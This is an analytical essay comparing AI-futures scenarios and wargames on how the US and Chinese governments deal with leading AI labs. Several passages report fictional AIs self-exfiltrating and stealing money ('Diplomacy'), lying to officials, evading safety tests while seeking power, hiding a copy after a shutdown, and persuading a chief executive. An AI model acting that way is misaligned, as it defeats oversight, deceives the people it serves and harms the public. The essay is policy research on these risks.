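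"Arms race", a scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, resembles Aschenbrenner's Project but has much worse results. The leading lab, FrontierAI, shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software. The president starts a secret public-private partnership that only 200 people are supposed to know about. FrontierAI wants to be the only partner, but the president brings in all three leading labs and has them work in government data centres cut off from the internet.

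China finds out quickly and merges its own AI companies into a state consortium. Just before the American site is ready, Chinese spies steal FrontierAI's weights with an insider's help. American officials hide the theft and retaliate with export controls and cyberattacks. In one ending China invades Taiwan, and in the other it blockades the island until a nuclear standoff produces a shaky truce. Aschenbrenner wants a government project because it would protect the weights. The European scenario depicts a dangerous period when the project has alarmed China but has not yet secured the labs.

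The US government acts more openly in "Diplomacy". FrontierAI voluntarily gives its model, Nova, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body. The center asks for a delay and approves a staged release nine months later. Nova has already planted hidden entry points in the company's systems. It copies itself to rented servers and steals around $140,000 through online scams. The president calls on companies to pause further releases, and senior people resign from both FrontierAI and the center.

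In the Centre for Future Generations scenario, another lab warns that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release. The American and Chinese leaders then agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models, but they allow development to continue in private because neither could verify a full ban. In the happier ending, dozens of countries sign a treaty under which companies need a licence, accept inspections and pay a 25% tax on AI. In the other ending, FrontierAI persuades a new president to let it run research agents on isolated Department of Energy computers, and Beijing does the same within days.

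The state is weaker in "Take-off". Government officials join company boards and the National Security Agency vets AI researchers. The companies accept this because they expect regulation to be worse. By late 2028 the president is worried about how much power FrontierAI has. He offers it government contracts and fewer legal obstacles if it gives the public access to its best model, but he does not seize the company. The chief executive resists until the model persuades him to agree.

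American companies also use their power against foreign governments. In the "Silicon blackmail" ending, Washington restricts the training of large open models, and the European Commission enforces its technology laws more strictly against American firms. The firms hint that they will leave. When the Commission refuses to yield, they start suspending services across the EU, where businesses have few alternatives. A European government in this scenario has no leading lab to seize or supervise, and its laws work only if the companies want to stay in its market.

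### Labs that take hints

Governments play a minor role for much longer in L Rudolf L's *A history of the future, 2025-2040* (2025), which uses the names of real companies. In 2025, the Trump administration tightens export controls and makes it easier to build power plants and data centres, but takes little other political action on AI. The labs need permits, Pentagon contracts and protection from tariffs on chips, so they have a tacit understanding with the government and usually act on its hints. This gives officials some influence without a law or an oversight committee, provided they know what to ask for.

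In late 2027 Anthropic's leaders meet President Trump and other senior officials to present a model that they believe is AGI. In AI 2027 a similar briefing puts AI near the top of the administration's agenda, but in this scenario the officials are unimpressed. AI took over most programming a year earlier, so they think the great change has already happened and see only another model. Other labs have also given them different accounts. Google describes AI as a gradual boost to the economy, while OpenAI plays down the possibility that AI will start to improve itself, because Sam Altman wants that process to get as far as possible before the government steps in.

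The labs can contradict one another because none is far enough ahead to be the only source of information. No warning shot settles the argument either. By 2027, tests show that advanced models could help someone engineer a pandemic, but nobody has done it, and governments do not care enough to impose strict controls.

In L Rudolf L's *A history of the future, 2025-2040*, the American state keeps its authority partly because the AI companies' interests conflict, even though its officials understand the technology poorly. One reader predicted that the companies would eventually replace the government. L Rudolf L disagreed, arguing that politicians are good at recognising threats to their power and that there is "only one government but several competing labs". The reader replied that a slow-moving government might still lose to companies that could automate an army.

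### A joint regime with China

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, has the government limit how fast every lab can develop AI. American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would also force labs to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). After several alarming demonstrations of what AI can do, the American president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China agrees because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Neither side has to trust the other:

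- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
- They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The planners estimate that they would find 98.5%.
- All these chips go to licensed data centres that both countries' inspectors can monitor.

Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train and sell models, but only in these data centres and only up to a capability limit, which the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments stop at models about as able as the most gifted humans and use them to work on alignment. The planners calculate that a country cheating with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which gives the regime a rough time limit. Other countries follow the rules in return for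 access to AI and a share of the wealth, but have almost no voting power.

Around 2040 in Plan A, governments give AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of seizing power, if researchers are very sure that the AIs are aligned. Human leaders still make ordinary policy. Aschenbrenner wants the government in command so that no private individual controls a superweapon. Plan A eventually takes that control away from presidents too, because a president could misuse it.

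Plan A assumes an unusually wise American government, so it cannot show that Washington would behave this way. Its makers tried to be realistic only about how other countries would react. *Introducing Plan A* suggests that trustworthy AI forecasters could help voters and politicians make good decisions, but the president has to propose the deal before most of those tools exist.

### What makes governments act, and who decides

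| Scenario | Trigger | Main instrument | Final say | Missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Frightening demonstrations; Chinese spying | Joint venture or defence contracts | A government chain of command | What happens if a lab refuses |
| AI Futures Project, three rival labs | Hospital deaths; a leak; China's lead | Access to weights; shutdown order; forced sale of computing power | The president, then an Oversight Committee | Lawsuits |
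| Centre for Future Generations, "Arms race" | A model with new hacking abilities | Secret public-private partnership | The president | How the three labs share control |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Diplomacy" | A model escapes and steals money | Limits on release, then licences or a supervised pilot | American and Chinese leaders, then treaty members in one ending | Congress |
| *A history of the future, 2025-2040*, to 2029 | No single event | Permits, contracts and hints | Unsettled | A warning shot |
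| AI Futures Project, Plan A | Repeated alarming demonstrations | Joint control of chips | Both governments, then partly AIs | Why America chooses so well |

How governments respond depends partly on what prompts them. When patients die or an AI robs the public, politicians have to be seen to act, so they pass laws or hold summits. When a lab privately shows officials a new weapon, they have a reason to keep both the weapon and their response secret. When neither happens, as in L Rudolf L's story, officials mostly carry on as before.

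Courts hardly matter in these stories. The AI Futures Project's OpenBrain loses its best model and most of its computing power within weeks, with no mention of a lawsuit from the company or its shareholders. Congress is more prominent. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, it has to provide trillions of dollars, and the hospital deaths lead it to pass a law. In "Arms race", however, it holds hearings only after the secret project is widely known, and learns very little from them.

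US allies do best when the US government needs something from them. They get seats on the Oversight Committee when Agent-4 is competing for their support, but in "Arms race", European intelligence services have to discover the American project for themselves.

When several labs are similarly advanced, the government also has to decide whose technology and managers to back. Aschenbrenner has the labs merge without saying whose model or chief executive would survive. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the choice depends at least partly on safety tests, and Elaris wins because its model seems more trustworthy than OpenBrain's. One reader of that scenario suggested naming the real companies and writing a separate forecast for each possible leader, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have behaved differently so far.

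## What happens when players take the parts of governments and labs?

The writer of a scenario decides what both the president and the chief executive do, and can have five rival companies give up their AI projects within a month if the plot requires it. In a wargame, different people play these leaders, and any of them can refuse, stall or lie. The AI Futures Project and the academics behind Intelligence Rising have run dozens of these games about companies close to building AGI.

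### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of a 2017 visit by Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher, to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER. Avin and others ran free-form games for the next two years, then wrote a full set of rules at a five-day workshop in 2019. They moved the game online when the Covid pandemic began. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen it since 2022.

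Four teams play, two as governments and two as technology companies. In the version that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, the teams were the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and the Chinese company Tencent. Each government team had a president and a defence chief, and each company team had a chief executive and a head of its AI lab. More recent sessions have included companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A round takes about half an hour and covers two years, and a game usually lasts four to six rounds.

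Every team has four resources. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for players, lists their uses:

- **Hard power** pays for military action.
- **Soft power** helps a team shape public opinion, attract researchers and pass laws.
- **Cyber power** lets a team hack the others or defend itself against them.
- **Budget** pays for more researchers and for increases in the other three.

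In each round a team takes two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of. A government could license its AI companies, spy on them or send in soldiers. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the limit of two as a way to make attention scarce. A president who uses both actions on a crisis over Taiwan, for example, has none left for the leading lab at home.

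Each team commits to its actions before knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out the results of all the actions together. A team may act in secret, in which case the facilitator tells only that team what happened. Under the rules in the slides, at least one of a team's two actions must be public.

Each team also has AI researchers, which the game calls talent, and assigns them to projects every round. The projects form a technology tree, in which later inventions depend on earlier ones. In the online version, one branch of the tree leads through better language models and models of the world, and the other through AIs that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Inventing a general language model gives a team another unit of talent, a product that completes users' text adds to its budget, and automated propaganda adds to its soft power.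 Some inventions also create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce.

The fourth and last level of the tree contains what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. One form is AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals of its own accord. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of more specialised systems that together can do the same range of work.

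The facilitator settles most actions by rolling several six-sided dice, and each five or six counts as a success. If an action needs only one success, one die gives it a one-in-three chance and three dice give it about a 70% chance. In the 2020 version, a research project got one die for each unit of talent, so a lab with many researchers could get many dice for one invention but could never be certain of getting it.

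A team wins if one of its four resources stays at least three points above everyone else's for a full turn, which is the game's version of a decisive strategic advantage. It also wins if it safely develops transformative AI. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team builds transformative AI without enough safety measures. The facilitator usually uses a closing dice roll to decide whether the safety measures were enough, and the teams' earlier safety research improves the odds.

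### A turn that went wrong

Players of one early online game have described how these rules work in practice. Over about six years of game time, the American team negotiated an agreement in which all four teams promised to give up most research into more powerful AI and concentrate on safety. The US government would police Alphabet, and the Chinese government would police Tencent. Several companies that nobody was playing, including OpenAI, had not signed, and the facilitator had them continue their research.

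The agreement also failed to limit China's cyber power. An earlier draft would have made China give up a point of cyber power and promise not to hack anyone, but the Chinese player left that line out of the final text. The American player signed in a hurry and did not notice. China had been building up its cyber power through secret moves since the first round, and it was now close to winning the game.

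In the next turn, slightly simplified here, the American team looked for a way to stop China from winning. It privately told Alphabet that it would ignore work on autonomous cyberweapons, which the agreement banned. Alphabet's player wanted to go further, reasoning that if anyone was going to build transformative AI, it should be Alphabet, because the company had the most researchers and had done the most safety work. Alphabet openly assigned its researchers to human-level decision-making, one step short of a working AGI.

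The American players had never agreed to this, but they had already used both their actions. They had about two minutes to object, and one of them later recalled being frustrated throughout. This player thought only afterwards of announcing that the army was moving into Alphabet and letting the facilitator decide whether that was legal.

China reacted faster. It attacked Alphabet's headquarters in California, using three points of hard power for the assault and seven of cyber power to damage the company's servers and hold off the American armed forces. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent, so the company could roll only one die to complete its AGI, and the roll failed.

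The American president, a hawk who had won office because of the crisis, then used nuclear weapons against China's technology companies and cyber forces. The strike failed because the targets were too widely dispersed. China now had no serious rivals, so it spent years testing the safety of a CAIS system before deploying it. The facilitator rolled a ten-sided die to decide whether the system was safe. It was, and China used it to establish communist rule over the world.

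In this game the US government had agreed to supervise the leading lab, Alphabet, but stopped once China seemed about to win. China's army shut the lab down. The American player later regretted ending supervision and partly blamed the rules, which allow one team to win or everyone to lose but don't allow teams to win together. The player had started the game wanting a cooperative institution, but ended up helping Alphabet gamble with everyone's survival because that seemed better than letting China win.

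Some other participants also doubted how realistic the game was. The player who ran China had played before, which gave China an advantage from the start. This player thought real Chinese leaders would care less about foreign conquests and more about keeping their own positions. The facilitator thought a real company in Alphabet's place would have done its research in secret.

### What governments did in 43 games

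Three of the game's designers, Avin, Gruetzemacher and James Fox, facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play, and then compared notes on what kept happening. Avin, Fox, Saeri and Gruetzemacher (2024) set out the results in an earlier version of the 2025 journal article.

Espionage was widespread. This matches the written scenarios, nearly all of which have China stealing from the leading lab, but the rules also encourage spying. One of each team's four resources is useful mainly for hacking and defending against it. Teams can spy in secret, and a player who gets caught faces brief embarrassment rather than prison or a trade war.

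The teams tended to form blocs along national lines, with each government backing its own companies. The set-up makes this likely, because when the four teams are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, each government has one domestic company and there is no European government or neutral country to ally with. Players still had some choice, though. In the games before 2020, Avin and colleagues also saw stable alliances between the two governments, between companies, and even between the heads of rival AI labs.

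Full nationalisation was rarer among the American teams than the Chinese teams. American teams also formed public-private partnerships, which the study counts as a form of nationalisation, but these often left the company to decide when the public or the army got the model. This arrangement resembles the early contract in AI 2027, under which no agency stops OpenBrain from releasing a model that outside testers have found alarming.

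However, the facilitators made American teams pass an extra check to nationalise a company, because the designers thought such a step would be harder in the United States. The gap between the two countries therefore partly reflects what three researchers believed about American politics. The facilitators also differed in how they handled a nationalisation, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. The players' contribution is harder to isolate, since a team that expects a difficult roll may never attempt it. The lack of control over deployment is better evidence about the players, because no rule obliged an American team to leave that decision with the company.

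American teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act, the law the president uses to rearrange the whole AI industry in AI 2027 and in its sequel about three rival labs. Players' actions were open-ended, so they could have invoked it at any time. But they had to think of it first, and nearly half of the games took place in Britain, where few people would know an American procurement law from 1950. Players also have only half an hour, much of it spent negotiating, whereas the forecasters of the AI Futures Project had months to look for a suitable legal instrument.

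The study's most worrying finding is that no team delayed deploying an advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns. The rules partly explain this. Suppose that a lab's system has a 70% chance of passing the closing safety roll. If the lab waits a turn, that chance rises to 90%, but there is a 50% chance that a rival will deploy first and end the game. Waiting therefore lowers the lab's chance of winning from 70% to 45%, so a team playing to win will deploy immediately.

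The calculation changes for a team that wants only to avoid catastrophe, whoever wins. If it deploys now, the world survives 70% of the time. If it waits, the world survives whenever its own improved system is safe or the rival's is, and waiting is better as long as the rival's system has more than a 50% chance of being safe. The American player in the online game realized during play that if survival matters enough, who wins hardly matters, but set the thought aside because it would have spoiled a competitive game.

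Real companies also have competitors, and a chief executive may care about winning as much as any player does. But if a real firm waits three months and a rival deploys first, it can still sell a better product later or ask its government to hold the others back. At the end of the online game, China took years over safety, but only after it had beaten everyone who might have used that time to overtake it.

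Axios quotes the study's finding that companies in a race usually stressed safety to governments while often giving it a low priority internally. This behaviour seems to have come largely from the players, since nothing in the rules required companies to mislead anyone. A government team had few ways to check what it was told. It could spend one of its two actions on inspecting or spying on a company, or take the chief executive's word, as the president does in AI 2027.

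The 2020 paper by Avin and colleagues noted that in almost all games, players pursued ever more advanced AI with every resource they could spare, even when earlier inventions had proved dangerous and nobody knew what the next one was good for. The rules again encourage this. According to the slides, a team must assign all of its researchers in every round, though it can assign them to safety work, and teams get richer through new inventions.

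International agreements, and their tendency to come under strain, recurred from game to game, according to both versions of the study. In the early games, teams reached agreements more easily when they started cooperating in the first rounds, or when a common danger appeared, such as an accident or an unsafe system nearing completion. Players would then overlook a surprising amount of earlier spying and sabotage. Axios reports that the designers have grown more worried over the years about attacks on the leader, like China's in the online game.

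American elections also made a large difference to the race in the game, which Gruetzemacher told Axios is "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". A game of Intelligence Rising covers ten years or more, so it includes several presidential elections, and a treaty that one president negotiated may mean little to the next. Players have to plan for a different sort of government halfway through, though whether they get one depends largely on the facilitator. In AI 2027, by contrast, events move so fast that only one election takes place in the decisive period.

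### Who played, and who kept the record

The same three people designed the game, ran it, judged the players' actions and wrote up the lessons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that the facilitators may have steered the stories, on purpose or without noticing. The three had also discussed their experiences with each other for years, so a pattern they all remember is weaker evidence than one reported by three strangers. They recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks, which did little to bring in other views.

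The method for collecting their impressions was more careful than an ordinary conversation. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, led it. The three facilitators first wrote down their answers to three questions separately:

- What do decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years?
- Which storylines and strategies kept coming back?
- How had running the game changed the facilitators' own minds?

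They then put the answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into groups and discussed what each group had in common.

The records of these games were thin, though. Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, summarizing the plot and ranking how prominent 11 themes had been, including espionage, military threats and agreements between states. They did so for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games they had also written a report for the client. Much of the rest came from memory, sometimes several years later, so a phrase such as "very rarely used" is a considered impression, not a count. Memory is probably reliable for the claim that no team ever delayed a deployment, since a facilitator would likely remember a team that did.

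The players were not typical officials or executives either. Five of the games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and many of whose members worry about AI. The other 38 were for groups that had asked to play:

| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and charities | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Other training courses | 6 |
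| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

The table has no separate row for governments, although the three games under "other" may have included some officials. At least 39 of the 43 games had some players who worked in AI development or AI policy, or were training to. That background helps in a game about technology, but people can know how a language model works without knowing how a cabinet reaches a decision. Avin and colleagues noticed a related problem in 2020. Many players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but not of what the head of an AI lab does day to day.

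None of the in-person games took place in China. Twenty-one were in Britain, seven in the United States, seven in continental Europe and Singapore, and eight were fully remote. The study's finding that Chinese teams nationalised companies more readily therefore mostly reflects how people in Britain and America, many of them students of AI policy, think Beijing behaves.

Players who already fear AI may see danger in every new invention, and so exaggerate how often governments would step in. But these players, who had a professional interest in AI risk, were also the people one would most expect to delay an unsafe model. They never did, so ordinary executives would probably not wait longer.

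Players in the same room were more inventive and paid more attention than online players, who, Gruetzemacher told Axios, tended to lose interest or answer their emails. The facilitators also found it harder to follow the whole plot online, with many private chats going on at once. They did not think this changed the stories that emerged, and they did not separate in-person and online games in their results.

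Since 2023, some sessions have used rules that add a policy tree alongside the technology tree. The policy tree draws on several years of research into how governments might regulate the most advanced models. The study leaves these games out, which is unfortunate because the policy tree could change what governments do. Under the older rules, players had to think of oversight committees, licences or inspections themselves. If players who can see such policies still leave companies in charge of deployment, inexperience will be a much weaker explanation.

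Technology Strategy Roleplay now covers other subjects too. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* announces a session on the charity's newer game, Science 2030, which simulates the next five years of AI in scientific research. The charity presents the game with experts from Google DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body. This puts a leading lab and part of the state on the same side, which seldom happens in Intelligence Rising.

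### The AI Futures Project's exercise

Each round of the AI Futures Project's exercise covers a few months, compared with two years in Intelligence Rising. A president in Intelligence Rising can spend six years of game time on a treaty, but in the AI Futures Project's exercise superintelligence arrives after perhaps three or four rounds, which leaves little time for Congress or the courts to act.

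The other large difference is that somebody plays the AI. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll at the end determines whether an AI is safe. Here, a dice roll at the start determines the AI's values, and only the AI's player knows the result. That player talks with the others throughout the game and can lie to a president who asks the AI for advice. An official who wants to know whether the leading model is safe has to test it or negotiate with it during the game, and may still be wrong at the end.

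In Adler's five-hour session, the AI he played became more capable with every round, including at training even more powerful AIs. He points out that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one would presumably have come up with better plans. A government that survives such an exercise may therefore still fail against a real superintelligence.

The games may also err in the other direction, by making AIs too persuasive. A participant in two other runs noticed how easily the AIs in the game persuaded people. By a certain point, everyone important has an AI adviser, and the AIs can exploit any disagreement among the humans. The participant was unsure whether real AIs would be that persuasive. In a role-play, an AI's arguments may work partly because the other players expect them to.

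Those two runs are particularly useful for judging what governments can achieve, because the organisers changed the quality of one government in each. In the first, the American president and his officials were far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect in reality. They led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, much as in Plan A, and the humans won easily.

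In the second run, which the organisers called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the cautious and competent one. It regarded both American domination and a catastrophe caused by AI as unacceptable. The American government, the labs, Europe and the AI safety community behaved roughly as the players expected them to in real life, and the AIs won easily.

Bargaining power explains much of the difference. An American government that offers a pause is giving up a race it would probably win, so China will accept almost any terms. A Chinese government that asks for a pause has much less to give up, and if Washington and the leading lab do not fear losing control of their AI, China can offer them nothing they want. In the first run, China could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they did not dare to oppose the United States.

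China also had little time, because the second run started about nine months before superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that the Chinese team could have played more aggressively and pushed for a deal sooner. There was only one run of each kind, and the AIs' values were drawn at random, so nobody can be sure how much of the contrast was due to the governments. A more obedient AI in the second run might have saved the Chinese government even if the Chinese team had played no better.

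The AI in the second run was hard to catch because it sought power while respecting certain ethical limits. The American labs' safety tests mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The labs could honestly show officials their test results, but the results didn't help catch the AI. An official on an oversight committee would have seen the same reassuring reports as the company.

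The AI also followed rules to some extent, which the players took from the guidelines that OpenAI has published for its real models. It put human rights first and then obeyed its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before anyone talks to it. When a power struggle broke out inside an American lab, physical control of the computers became very important, because whoever had it could write those instructions. This is an argument for a government to put its own people in the data centre as well as on the board, but it applies only if the AI still takes orders.

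The five largest groups of AIs had about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. AIs in the leading lab's data centres made up about 20% of the world's AI population at first, and a little over half at one point. They all worked from nearly the same instructions, towards the same company's goals. The public could use advanced models during part of the game, but this made little difference to the result.

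Later, conventional missiles destroyed many of the data centres. Taiwan then became even more important, because a month's production of new chips from its factories was now a larger share of the chips that remained. A government that bombs its rival's data centres to gain time, as the Pentagon plans to do as a last resort in AI 2027, may therefore give both sides a stronger reason to fight over Taiwan.

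Another run, in Washington, tested whether a frightened government can still act in time. One of the players, who took part alongside former officials and well-known thinkers on AI, describes it in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*. The AI openly turned against humans, which gave the players as clear a warning as they could have wanted. Governments agreed to shut it down everywhere and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable copy had hidden itself on a few computers. In discussing the final position, the players largely agreed that the copy would find a way back to power and that they had lost.

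The governments in that game recognised the danger, cooperated across borders and gave up the technology, which is almost everything that critics say real governments would not do. They failed because of a few months' delay, and because the players judged that the AI could recover with only a handful of computers. That judgment is open to dispute, because a model on a few machines can run only a few copies of itself, and the players agreed that its comeback would probably succeed without playing it out.

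Earlier runs helped to shape AI 2027, so the story and the game are not independent. If later players also race, form an oversight committee too late or lose to a misaligned AI, this is partly because they start in a world that earlier players helped to invent. The two unusual runs are more informative here because the organisers changed one of the story's main assumptions, and the ending was completely different when the American government was the careful one.

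### Exercises inside the AI companies

People from AI companies have played in both groups' games, and the companies also run their own. Wilkins, citing an Axios report, writes that by October 2026 leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had been working through their responses to imaginary crises, such as somebody using a company's products for a massive cyberattack, or a model causing a catastrophe that turns the public against the industry.

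OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of possible events, and said it does not regard these events as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Both companies had reasons to take the second kind of crisis seriously. In a *Wall Street Journal* poll in late September 2026, 63% of American adults supported an immediate pause in AI development, and in a *Politico* survey about two thirds were at least moderately afraid that AI could destroy humanity. Wilkins also mentions reports from the same month that Anthropic was building a system to monitor anti-AI protest movements.

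A political revolt rarely decides the outcome in the older games. Intelligence Rising represents public feeling only as soft power and a global stability score, and neither it nor the AI Futures Project's exercise normally has a team playing voters. The companies appear to expect that angry voters could force a government to act against a leading lab even if officials would rather leave the lab alone.

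Such exercises have one clear advantage over the Cambridge game. Executives who rehearse a crisis at their own company know what it can do and what they would be willing to give up, while a student playing a chief executive may have to guess. The portrayal of the government is more doubtful. OpenAI did not say who plays the president, Congress or the regulators, and if company staff take these parts, they may well imagine a government that is easier to persuade than the real one.

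## What do officials choose in exercises about an AI crisis?

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, people play the president's senior advisers, but nobody plays the AI lab. The players often want information and technical help from AI companies, and they doubt that the government could manage without it.

### A two-hour meeting

At the simulated Principals Committee meeting, an expert briefs the players on a crisis, using invented intelligence reports and news, and answers their questions. The players discuss what the United States should try to achieve and review several courses of action that their staffs have supposedly drafted. After they discuss what to advise the president, the scenario moves forward, usually with the crisis getting worse, and they repeat the process. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first advice. Some groups also work backwards from the disaster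 to identify what someone could have done to prevent it.

Each player represents a post, but does not have to imitate anyone who has held it or stick to its usual interests. The players' recommendations in the first turn do not affect the second. A group that advises the president to disconnect every robot in the country will still hear, a week later in the story, that rogue AIs are spreading. Every group therefore faces much the same two problems, which makes the runs easier to compare, but no group finds out whether its advice would have worked.

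RAND chose this format because it expects the US government to make most of its AI policy in response to crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports no votes and does not count how many groups preferred each option. RAND's analysts intend to judge which policies are best once they have run a single scenario enough times. For now, the results are better evidence of what players felt they lacked than of what they would have done.

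By October 2025 the sessions had totaled more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven. Four of the after-action reports cover 46 runs in total, a small part of the hundreds RAND has now held.

### When the leading lab asks for help

Two Moonshots is the RAND scenario closest to the situation in AI 2027. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company claims it has already reached AGI and asks for direct government support.

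Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report on six runs of the scenario. The players first had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the company's announcement. Both rested on technical claims, and a company that wants public money has a reason to exaggerate. The players wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage.

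The players also debated what was holding the AI companies back. Many favoured investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give labs access to sensitive or even classified data. A lab would want all of these, so the government could have asked for something in return, such as a seat on the company's board or the right to test each new model before release. The players wanted a framework for dealing with such companies, which could settle terms like these before a crisis.

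The players disagreed about what the support was for. Those who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American research or hold back China's. Those more worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The players' definitions of AGI also affected the response they wanted. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its normal procedures.

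An understanding with Beijing would require Washington to hold back its own leading lab, which has just asked for help to go faster. A real company that asked for support and was restricted instead might lobby Congress, go to court or threaten to move abroad. In the exercise, the company makes its request and takes no further part. Predd and colleagues do not mention a takeover in their summary of the six runs, but somebody may well have proposed one, since a summary leaves out many passing suggestions.

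### Rogue agents

In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking control of factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

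In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to head off further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Because mobilising against China would make it hard to get China's help, the players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. One was to isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised. If a data centre's owner objected, this could amount to a seizure, even though the company's ownership and management would not change.

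All four groups wanted to switch off dangerous machines without shutting down everything else. They thought the government was poorly equipped to do so, and they did not know which systems were most at risk. They would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that make, sell and operate the machines. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, in case an infected system no longer obeyed commands. In two groups, players raised concerns about security and civil rights.

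Most of the companies in this discussion own or make equipment, while the AI labs appear mainly as experts. Players wanted to capture copies of the rogue agents and study them, trace their owner, and find out whether the attack was an accident. Some thought the government should have its own team for this, and others preferred to partner quickly with the labs, which employ much of the talent and may have better tools. But if the agents had escaped from one of these labs, the government would be relying on a suspect to help investigate.

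In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI. With rogue AIs at large, they wanted the government to have a plan for keeping AI research and development going so that the country could quickly produce better defences. Needing that research makes the leading lab more valuable to the government and harder to close.

All four groups also wanted to strike back at the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. The groups were much less specific about how to make a company cooperate, and Smith and colleagues report no proposal to take over a company.

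Only 17 of the 50 players in these runs took part as current or former US officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. One group had a single official among its 12 players, while another consisted entirely of 11 officials. Smith and colleagues report that all four groups, including the officials-only group, wanted the selective shutdowns, the counterattack and the cooperation with China. Only two groups discussed how the public would react, including whether citizens should destroy dangerous machines themselves, and this may have concerned the analysts more than the officials.

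### A pandemic and an economic crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an AI has helped create a new virus, and its accidental release causes a global pandemic while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

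These players argued about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people and states most likely to misuse them. Restrictions might make the country safer but could also slow science and business. Above all, the players wanted better biological surveillance and earlier warning of outbreaks, which the government could largely organise without an AI lab. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a short third-party summary, the exercises suggested that advanced AI probably could not be contained. Players preferred to make society more resilient, partly through public-private partnerships.

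This is partly because the exercise starts after the pandemic has begun, when a government can't stop the virus by seizing the lab whose model helped design it. If the exercise began a month earlier, with a lab reporting that its newest model could design such a virus, the players would have to decide whether to block the model's release. No agency in AI 2027 blocks a release, so this decision would be worth rehearsing.

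More than half of the 46 runs were about economic disruption. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could very quickly put whole categories of workers out of work and overwhelm existing safety nets.

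In one of the two scenarios, players take the parts of business and civil society leaders, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a page on a public discussion site. But a chief executive worried about staff and customers has different problems from a lab head who has just received a shutdown order.

### When the government has backed the developer

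RAND Europe's three sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France are better evidence about officials. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer.

The public funding made it harder for the players to act against the developer, because they would be admitting that the government had supervised it badly and damaging a company they considered a strategic asset. A minister who has praised a company and paid for its computers also has a personal reason to hope that its problems are minor. A partnership may therefore not give the state the control that some people expect.

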